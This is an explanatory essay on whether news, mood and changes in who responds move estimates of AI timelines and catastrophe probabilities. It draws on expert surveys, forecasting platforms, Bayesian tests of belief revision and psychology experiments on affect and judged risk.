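# Do News and Public Mood Move Estimates of AI Timelines and AI Risk?

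## What the estimates are and how news could move them

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability spread over future years, and people tend to quote its median, the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. A catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is the chance someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Timelines have moved sharply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, often just after a well-known model release, but catastrophe probabilities have not always moved with them. Some of this movement is a response to evidence about what AI can do, and some may come from attention, mood, imitation or changes in who is giving the estimates.

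Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. Each survey and forecasting platform defines AGI in its own way, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without the definition used.

### Who gives the estimates, and to what question

The best-known series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation instead of every task. Both questions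 are about what is feasible, not what employers choose to adopt.

Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. On risk, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

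The estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the estimated date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was nearly 70 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Comparisons over time therefore need identical questions, and AI Impacts has kept its own almost unchanged since 2016.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. Its AGI question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a demanding definition. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,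 at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast. For each question, it combines users' forecasts into a community prediction, giving recent ones more weight. On a 2026 listing, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system, but only 168 had forecast whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The community prediction for extinction was 1%. This is compatible with the researchers' 5% because the two questions differ. Metaculus requires literal extinction within five years of AGI, while the researchers could also count permanent disempowerment, and most versions of their question had no time limit.

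Individual forecasters publish their own dates and explain their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Pollsters ask the public how worried they are more often than they ask for a probability. The probabilities the public gives can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave extinction risks nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The much lower answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to reply in the form "1 in X".

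Officials and journalists pay attention to these estimates. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, a policy research organisation, addressed their first recommendations mainly to the US government. They describe war games in 2024 in which participants' policy advice changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The paper on the 2016 researcher survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), drew on 352 respondents and was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year, according to AI Impacts. The Economist has covered LEAP, which is how Wladawsky-Berger (2025) first heard of it. When the Metaculus dates moved, the technology news site The Decoder reported the change under the heading "General AI is now expected much sooner". Later forecasters read such coverage and learn about other forecasters' views from it, though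 it may contain nothing new about AI.

### A model release is both news and evidence

Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey and their next one in autumn 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Anthropic released its first two Claude models, and two widely publicized letters about AI safety drew many signatures. The respondents' median HLMI date was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The improved systems gave respondents a good reason to expect HLMI sooner, but they had also seen months of headlines, which are a poor reason beyond the facts they report. A single before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the shift came from each.

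A large revision is not a sign of error either. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) treat major releases as information about both current ability and the rate of progress in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* On that view, a model that does more than a forecaster expected should move the forecaster's dates earlier, and a disappointing one should move them later. If everyone already expects a strong model in the spring, its arrival should change little. Outside observers rarely have a record of what each forecaster expected just before a release, so they usually can't tell how much of a surprise it was.

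So we can learn very little just from knowing that an average estimate shifted. News can move the average in five ways, which differ in how long the shift lasts, which questions it affects and whose answers it changes. Those details can be more informative than the shift alone.

| Way | How long the shift should last | Which estimates should shift | Whose estimates should shift |
|---|---|---|---|
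| New evidence | Until later evidence overturns it | Those the evidence bears on | Everyone who learns of it, specialists included |
| Attention to evidence already available | Much the same | Those the evidence bears on | Mainly people who had not known or weighed it |
| Mood | Until the feeling passes | Unrelated risks as well | People exposed to the coverage, whatever they knew before |
| Deference to what others now say | While the opinion others hold lasts | Those on which others have spoken | People who have seen the others' views |
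| Composition effect | As long as the new mix of people lasts | Any on which newcomers differ from earlier respondents | Nobody's |

A clear case of new evidence came in late 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o3. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, had been 2%, and o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a forecasting survey that the website AI Digest had open at the time. The median forecast made before the announcement was for a score below 24% at the end of 2025, so it was already too low. Forecasts submitted afterwards were much higher on FrontierMath and generally higher on a related test of AI research skills. The announcement would not have explained a jump that week in the judged risk of, say, a nuclear accident.

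ChatGPT is the standard example of news drawing attention to evidence that was already available. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, 2023). His colleague John Schulman added that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability. Mira Murati, also of OpenAI, told the investment firm a16z that the technology was fundamentally the same but the public reaction was totally different. A developer who had used the earlier models had little reason to change their timeline in December 2022, but someone who had never seen a language model write an essay had plenty of reason to, and no reason to change it back later.

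That example is not clear-cut, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That demand was new information even if the model was not, since money and talent tend to follow demand. Attention can also make people change an estimate too much. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a vivid demonstration may move their estimates more than its facts justify. The excess should shrink as the memory fades, so it is hard to distinguish from an effect of mood by timing alone.

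Mood affects estimates through the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. The Moltbook episode of January 2026 could have affected estimates of AI risk in this way. More than a million AI agents appeared to be running a social network of their own, and the story drew public attention. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that humans had largely directed. Sarma and colleagues cite the episode as a case in which talk about AI went beyond the evidence. If someone raised their probability of catastrophe that week out of unease and lowered it two weeks later, the reversal could reflect a change in mood, but it could equally be a reasonable response to the security findings. Spillover into unrelated risks is the better test. Moltbook has no bearing on the danger of earthquakes or epidemics, so if people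 who had just read about it rated those dangers higher, that would suggest their feelings had influenced their judgment.

Forecasters can defer to one another whenever they can see one another's forecasts. The page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a table that shows the community's quartiles next to a column for the user's own. LEAP goes further, because its AGI question asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so answering it partly means forecasting colleagues' opinions. Copying can be sensible, as other people may know more, but it leads to double counting. If nine forecasters adopt a tenth's date, the ten forecasts look like a consensus but contain only one person's information. If forecasters are deferring to a prominent person, their forecasts should cluster more tightly around that person's date after it is announced, whether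 or not a lab has released anything.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They also warn that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This weakens their argument, because agreement among the three methods adds evidence only to the extent that the people behind them reached their views separately.

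A composition effect is a change in the survey result that occurs because different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 people say 2060 and 40 say 2040, so the median is 2060. A famous AI release then attracts a younger crowd to the topic, and in the next survey 40 people say 2060 and 60 say 2040, which moves the median to 2040.

Groups do differ by this much. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and found that which conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at the meeting on human-level AI expected it sooner and with less uncertainty. The paper also reports an earlier survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039.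 Self-selected forecasters can be even further from the average researcher. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey of researchers, only 38% gave such outcomes a chance of 10% or more. News also attracts new forecasters. The Metaculus question on general AI had 1,499 forecasters at one point and about 1,900 by 2026, and the newcomers may not resemble the earlier forecasters.

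### Cross-sections, panels and event studies

Whether a composition effect can go unnoticed depends on the study's design. The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample each time. Between 2022 and 2023 the team also widened its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, though Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a change in their response rate would by itself move the average date. AI Impacts limits the problem by writing to every author it can reach, paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic.

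A panel surveys the same people more than once. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026, so any change in their average comes from people changing their minds. But people drop out of panels, and those who stay may be the most engaged. Nine months of AI news also separate the two LEAP waves, so a change between them cannot be attributed to any one release. The AI Digest survey's before-and-after comparison covers only a few weeks around a single announcement, which makes a change easier to attribute, but different people may have answered before and after it, some perhaps because o3 had caught their interest.

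An event study compares an estimate just before and just after a dated event, and checks the difference against ordinary dates. Andrews and Farboodi used this method to study yields on US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so they checked how often equally large changes would appear if the release dates had fallen at random within each calendar year. Pooling many releases also reduces the effect of coincidences, such as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which MIT Sloan notes happened close to one release in an earlier version of the study. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus date for AGI had moved earlier or later around each one, because a new model can disappoint.

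The same method suits a Metaculus history or a daily poll, but it has two difficulties that Andrews and Farboodi also faced. Yields seemed to start moving before the release, plausibly because outside experts had early access to some models, so a narrow window misses part of the response. A wide window overlaps with the next release. Four leading labs released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, so a window of a month on either side of any one of them includes the other three. Even a clean result shows only that the estimate moved with the event. To learn which of the five ways moved it, the researcher also needs to ask the same people, before and after the release, questions whose answers it should not have changed.

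## How a consistent forecaster should revise

Nobody can yet score most AGI dates or catastrophe probabilities against an outcome, but an observer can still check whether one person's successive estimates are consistent with each other, even without an opinion on when AGI will come. The usual standard is a Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory and who revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The theory restricts only how the estimates change, so a Bayesian can start from a poor estimate and stay wrong for years.

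### The average revision is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, but expects to be at 40% on average after the next big model release. The forecaster already expects evidence that will raise the estimate by ten points on average, so the consistent estimate today is 40%. In general, a consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule is called the martingale property of beliefs, after the mathematical term for a quantity that behaves this way. Many AI forecasters know it as conservation of expected evidence, which is also the title of a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

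A consistent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, because the rule covers the size of a revision as well as its direction. Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) lists the opposite claim, a common shorthand for the rule, as an error. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened in the years before, gives it a 40.1% chance of arriving within the next ten years. If the first year passes without AGI, only nine years remain and the probability drops to 37.0%. If AGI does arrive that year, the probability rises to 100%. The forecaster is 95% sure that the next revision will be downward, but the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 40.1%, because the upward revision is so much larger.

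The same reasoning limits how far a forecaster can expect their estimate to move. Someone at 10% can give at most a one-in-four chance to ever reaching 40%. If the chance were any higher, the average of their possible future estimates would be above 10%, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case.

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, disputes this rule. He argues that a rational person can sometimes foresee which way their beliefs will move, and he applies the idea to political polarization. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the rule, which the tests below assume.

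### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the martingale property into a test that an observer can run without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with uncertainty reduction, which is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is negative if the forecaster ends up less sure than before. For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, whatever the evidence and however it arrives, so a forecaster whose probability moves a lot should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

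The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let the forecaster move from p to q in one step.

1. The movement is (q − p)².
2. The uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).
3. Movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (1 − 2p)(q − p), because the q² terms cancel.
4. Before the step, the forecaster knows p but not q. By the martingale property q − p averages zero, so the product in line 3 averages zero too.
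5. Over several steps the movements add up. So do the uncertainty reductions, because each step begins at the uncertainty where the last one ended. A sum of terms that each average zero also averages zero.

The squares are essential. With plain distances in their place, a consistent forecaster who takes enough tiny steps can cover almost any total distance.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875. This equals the starting uncertainty because the final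 uncertainty is always zero.

Two forecasters might both start at 10% for some AI event and end at 35%. The first changes its estimate by 30, −25 and 20 percentage points, whose squares are 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.04. The second rises steadily. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

| Forecasts | Movement | Uncertainty, start and end | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
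| 10%, 40%, 15%, 35% | 0.1925 | 0.09, 0.2275 | −0.1375 | 0.33 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 35% | 0.0225 | 0.09, 0.2275 | −0.1375 | 0.16 |

The second forecaster never reversed direction but still has an excess of 0.16, because of the factor (1 − 2p) in line 3 of the proof. Below 50% this factor is positive, so upward revisions add to the excess and downward revisions subtract from it. Above 50% the signs swap. In effect, the test measures drift toward 50%. A catastrophe probability that rises gradually from 5% to 20% counts as excess movement, while a probability of AGI by 2035 that rises from 60% to 90% counts as too little movement. Revisions that start from 50% add nothing to the excess, so the test would not detect a forecaster who jumps from 50% to 75% every time.

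Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) explain in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that a clearly positive average excess across many forecasts usually suggests overreaction to news, while a clearly negative one usually suggests underreaction. Forecasters who neglect their earlier estimates also produce an excess, because they in effect forget old evidence whenever new evidence arrives.

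### Why a single record settles so little

Neither forecaster in the table has shown any inconsistency. The zero in the theorem is an average over all possible outcomes, and anyone who ends up less certain than they began has a positive excess, since movement can't be negative. For example, a consistent forecaster at 10% might be waiting for a report that will either rule the event out or raise its probability to 35%. For the average to stay at 10%, the chance of the first result must be 5/7 and the chance of the second 2/7. A drop to zero gives an excess of −0.08 and a jump to 35% gives 0.20, so the average excess, weighted by those chances, is zero. But an observer who checks on the forecaster only after a jump will see only the excess of 0.20.

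The martingale property limits how often a Bayesian can produce each record. The steady climb from 10% to 35% can happen at most 29% of the time. For the erratic record, multiplying the limits for its three steps (25%, 71% and 43%) gives a maximum of just under 8%. That is a little suspicious for a forecaster picked at random, but much less so for one who was noticed because their estimates jumped around.

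Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single record would justify rejecting consistency. For a question that starts at 10%, a Bayesian's total movement should exceed 1.64 less than 5% of the time. The erratic forecaster's total is only 0.1925, and it would take 19 swings of 30 points to pass 1.64. It is even harder to show from one record that a forecaster moved too little. Their example is a politician who will win unless they commit a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises the probability slightly, so it can go from 50% to certainty with a total movement close to zero.

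The practical test is therefore whether the average excess across many independent records differs from zero. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement in those records is at least 3. A question that starts at 10% and is followed until it resolves contributes 0.09 on average, so the test needs more than 30 such questions. In their data on nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasters moved about 20% more than they should have.

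AGI questions can't provide anything like that, because AGI arrives only once. The Metaculus users who have forecast the first general AI system all saw the same model releases, so their records are closer to copies of one another than to independent records. Asking separately about 2030, 2035 and 2040 produces more numbers from the same events. Questions about next year's benchmark scores resolve more often, but the same surprises affect all the questions for a given year.

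Extinction questions have a further problem because only survivors can run the test. If a forecaster gives extinction a 10% probability and the danger passes, the probability falls to zero and the excess is −0.08. If extinction happens, the excess is 0.72, which would offset the negative results on average, but nobody is left to record it. Even perfectly consistent extinction forecasts would therefore look as if the forecasters had moved too little.

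Published figures also contain noise, which inflates movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people with Bayesian beliefs reported them imprecisely. Measured movement was about 2% too high when 95% of the reports fell within a band 10 points wide, and about 8% too high when the band was 20 points wide. They argue against dismissing all such noise as measurement error, since someone whose actual belief wanders at random isn't a Bayesian. Group averages are even harder to interpret, because the theorem concerns one person's probability and an average also moves when the makeup of the group changes.

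### Median dates follow different rules

The martingale property holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035, but not for the median dates that headlines usually report.

The forecaster described earlier gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 13.5 years, so the median is 13.5 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 5%, so the median is still 13.5 years away and the median date is a year later. After ten such years, the forecaster has moved the median date a decade later without changing their view of AI.

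On average, the forecaster expects the median to slip by roughly four months in the coming year, because there is a 95% chance that it moves a year later and a 5% chance that AGI arrives and the date moves about 12.5 years earlier. A forecaster who keeps the same calendar date through three years without AGI has changed their mind, raising the implied yearly chance of AGI from 5% to about 6.4%.

The mean date does obey the martingale property. For the same forecaster, it is 20 years away. There is a 95% chance that the first year passes without AGI, which moves the mean one year later, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives that year, which moves it 19 years earlier. Weighted by their chances, these changes cancel exactly. But Augenblick and Rabin proved that a record of mean dates can't be used to test a forecaster's consistency unless the observer also knows how widely the forecaster spread the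 possibilities. For any sequence of means, however erratic, there is some pattern of evidence under which a Bayesian would produce it almost every time. If a forecaster gives a small chance to a very late date, modest evidence can move the mean by decades, and anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date.

Medians are also very sensitive to changes in the yearly chance when that chance is low. Each row of the table shows how the median moves when a forecaster raises a constant yearly chance by one percentage point.

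| Yearly chance of AGI | Median, in years from now | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 34 to 23 | 18% to 26% |
| 5% to 6% | 13.5 to 11.2 | 40% to 46% |
| 10% to 11% | 6.6 to 5.9 | 65% to 69% |

In the top row, the median comes forward by more than 11 years, while the chance of AGI within a decade rises by only eight points. Likewise, the 13-year shift in the researchers' HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 could have accompanied a fairly modest change in their expectations for the next decade. In the bottom row, the median moves by about eight months. Going from 2% to 3% is a larger proportional revision, but that explains only part of the difference, since raising 10% by half, to 15%, would bring the median forward by only a little over two years. So if a release moves a sceptic's date by a decade and an enthusiast's by months, the sceptic hasn't necessarily reacted more strongly.

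### A test for whole distributions

An observer can avoid the problem with medians if the forecaster publishes a full probability distribution over years. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) fix a threshold and track the probability that the outcome falls below it. For an AGI forecast, the observer would choose a year, say 2040, and record at each revision the probability that AGI arrives by the end of that year. These probabilities all refer to one fixed event, so the martingale property applies to them.

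Foster and Stine run two checks on such a series. The first is calibration over time. Across many forecasts, a plot of later probabilities against earlier ones should cluster around the diagonal, and the earlier probabilities should not help predict the next change. The second is volatility. If π is the initial probability that the outcome falls below the threshold, the squared changes up to the outcome should add up to π(1 − π) on average. With the threshold at the forecaster's initial median, π is 50% and the expected total is 0.25. A higher average total means that the forecasts move more than they should.

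The volatility check also works before the outcome is known. Foster and Stine add the current uncertainty, p(1 − p), to the sum of squared changes so far, and show that for a consistent forecaster the expected value of this total never changes. For the erratic forecaster above, the total rises from 0.09 to 0.42, an increase of 0.33, which matches the excess found earlier.

The forecaster with the constant 5% annual chance passes both checks even though the median keeps moving later. If the threshold is that forecaster's initial median, 13.5 years ahead, the probability of arrival before that date starts at 50%. After a year without AGI, it falls to 47.4%. But there was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive during the year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%.

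Applying this to AI timelines takes more data than most forecasters publish. A median alone is not enough. AI Impacts respondents give enough points for a rough curve, but each survey draws a new sample. An observer could use the quartiles on Metaculus to estimate the probability before a chosen year, but the crowd's membership changes. Tracking several years at once doesn't help much either. When Foster and Stine followed five thresholds in a simulation, the five probabilities were highly correlated.

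### Carlsmith on fear that people could have foreseen

In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the martingale property to question a pattern he had seen in other people and in himself. Many people who had not worried about an AI catastrophe become much more worried after trying a new model. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But someone who already expects much better models, and who would be frightened on using one, should be nearly that frightened now.

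Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model. Someone is 80% sure that it will be alarmingly capable. Ahead of time, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then the model arrives, it is as capable as they expected, and they find themselves at 50%. Had they foreseen that reaction, their overall figure would have been 42% from the start. In principle, someone could profit from the mismatch. The forecaster would have agreed in advance that, if GPT-6 proved alarming, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, and by their own later estimate that ticket is worth $50. (Collecting on it would be another matter.)

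Carlsmith also points out that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. Likewise, someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe should think it very unlikely that they will ever become hopeful.

His own estimates were an awkward case. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if such systems are built. He soon decided that he would be far more frightened than that in the presence of such machines, and he more than doubled his overall estimate. Risk estimates can change for reasons other than timelines, and shorter timelines alone could not have produced this revision. Even certainty that the systems would exist by 2070 would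 have raised the 5% only to 7.7%, so he must also have judged the systems themselves more dangerous.

Carlsmith attributes the gap to the difference between believing something in the abstract and feeling its force up close. This explanation is harder to establish than the arithmetic. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but, as Carlsmith says, they shouldn't raise it beforehand. He trusts his later self on AI because that self will have seen more. Someone who thinks the later fear is mostly mood should instead discount the 50%. The martingale property shows that the early and late estimates conflict, but not which one to correct. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old estimate just to look consistent, when it may simply have been wrong.

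### Surprise, distrust and one-way runs

The jump from 18% to 50% is an error only if the person expected the model. If they had given an alarmingly capable GPT-6 a 20% chance instead of 80%, and put the risk at 50% if it came and 10% if it didn't, their overall estimate would still be 18%. The model's arrival would still raise it to 50%, but the revision would be consistent. An observer who saw only the two risk estimates couldn't tell this person from the first. Someone at 18% can consistently give at most a 36% chance of ever reaching 50%, so the argument applies only to people who thought such a model more likely than that and would move to 50% if it arrived.

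Whether Carlsmith's charge applies in a particular case therefore depends on what people expected beforehand. Some releases have surprised even those who follow AI closely, as o3's FrontierMath score did in late 2024. Other evidence can also arrive around the same time as a model. Someone who hadn't expected so many experts to sign the AI safety letters of 2023 had grounds for more worry even if GPT-4 didn't surprise them. One remedy is to write expectations down. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a response to Carlsmith, lists predictions about AI for about a year ahead and notes how its author should update if they turn out wrong.

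A consistent forecaster can also look inconsistent because they doubt the source. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models someone who applies Bayes' rule but isn't sure that the information means what the sender says it means. Suppose a lab announces a result that has a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who starts at 20% for AGI being near and trusts the lab completely should move to 43%. A second forecaster starts at the same estimate but thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is exaggerating, in which case it had a 50% chance of making the announcement whether or not AGI is near. That forecaster should move only to 28%. If they later try the model and find that the announcement was accurate, they should also move to 43%. This later revision would look like a reaction to old news, even though it was prompted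 by new evidence that the news was true.

Carlsmith accepts that a consistent person can sometimes expect to grow more worried, and he gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign and raise your estimate of the risk to 10%, and you can foresee this from the start. Someone who thinks AGI is probable but a resulting catastrophe is unlikely is in a similar position, and should expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer. But the foreseeable rise in the boat example is only two percentage points, which wouldn't justify a jump to 50%.

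Longer runs of revisions in one direction can come from learning slowly about something that doesn't change. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard to control, which would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe, or easy to control, which would mean 2%. The forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe is then 11%. Each year brings one sign, which points the right way 60% of the time. The first sign will move the probability to 12.8% or 9.2%, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. But if AI is in fact hard to control, most signs will point upward, and the probability will tend to climb toward 20%. The martingale property still holds for the forecaster, who doesn't know whether AI is hard to control. An observer who looks back once the answer is clear will see a long run in one direction and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster updated too slowly.

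Economists have found the same puzzle in professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth, where errors run in the same direction for long periods and recent revisions help to predict them. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that Bayesian forecasters would produce these patterns if they had to learn about hard-to-infer features of the economy as they went along. The long-run pace of AI progress could well be such a feature. If so, fast progress would lead even consistent forecasters to move their predicted dates steadily earlier.

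The limits on size also apply during a run. A forecaster who starts at 5% should give themselves at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 50%. A thousand forecasters could all make this climb without violating the limit, because they may all be responding to the same unlikely events.

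## Experiments on mood, vivid events and judged risk

Experiments can show whether mood or attention moved an estimate, which a forecaster's record rarely can. The researcher randomly assigns some participants to read a frightening story. If they then judge a risk differently from the other participants, by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1980s, mostly on causes of death, technologies and terrorism. More recently, political scientists have used the same method with headlines about AI.

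### A story about one death

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how common various risks were. These readers gave higher estimates than people who hadn't read the report, across a wide range of risks. The increases were no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story. Johnson and Tversky had expected a report of a death from cancer, for example, to raise estimates for other diseases more than estimates for floods. A report of a happy event lowered estimates by about as much as a tragic one raised them.

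The general rise in estimates suggests that readers carried a bad mood from the story into whatever they judged next. If the story had worked by bringing similar deaths to mind, estimates for similar risks should have risen most. Spillover into unrelated risks is therefore a useful test for mood. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, call the study a classic demonstration of how feelings can affect judgments of risks unrelated to what caused those feelings.

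### Liking a technology and judging it safe

Besides passing moods, people have lasting feelings about particular things, such as nuclear power or AI. According to the affect heuristic, they consult those lasting feelings when they judge risk. People tend to give lower risk ratings to things they rate as more beneficial. For example, they tend to rate vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and smoking and food additives as the reverse. Yet in the real world, risk and benefit probably tend to go together, because societies usually ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) used the affect heuristic to explain this mismatch. It proposed that both ratings come from one feeling, so someone who likes a technology will rate it as both useful and safe.

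Their first experiment tested whether the link gets stronger when people have little time to think. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest took as long as they liked. The team calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out two extreme items. A correlation of −1 would mean the ratings moved in perfect opposition, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

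That difference is only borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.05 on the paper's one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.11. The gap looks larger when the correlations are calculated for each item across students, averaging −0.37 under pressure and −0.12 without it, but these figures come from the same 54 people.

The second experiment was larger, with more than 200 students at the University of Oregon. They rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text on either the risks or the benefits of each technology, and rated all three again. One text described the nuclear industry's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Its readers' average rating for the risks of nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average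 rating for the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

Many individuals didn't respond this way. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction in only half of the trials. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Both predicted changes therefore occurred in fewer than a quarter of the trials.

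Reasoning could also explain some of the result. The text on nuclear power's benefits said that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, which a reader could take as a sign that it was reasonably safe. Finucane and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out. The main finding held up, however, when Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies in 2021. Judged risks and benefits again moved in opposite directions, except that telling people a technology had low benefits didn't raise its judged risk. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to raise judged risk in the original experiment.

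If the affect heuristic applies to AI, people who are simply delighted by a new model should rate AI as more useful and less dangerous. But more capable AI can plausibly do more harm as well as more good, so a forecaster who is impressed by the model has reason to move their dates earlier and, if anything, to raise their catastrophe probability. If dates moved earlier after a release while catastrophe probabilities fell, a change in how people felt about AI could be part of the reason. The same pattern could also occur if the model was better behaved than people had expected.

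### Fear and anger after September 11

Different bad feelings can affect judged risk differently. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people. They attribute this to angry people feeling certain and in control, while frightened people feel the opposite.

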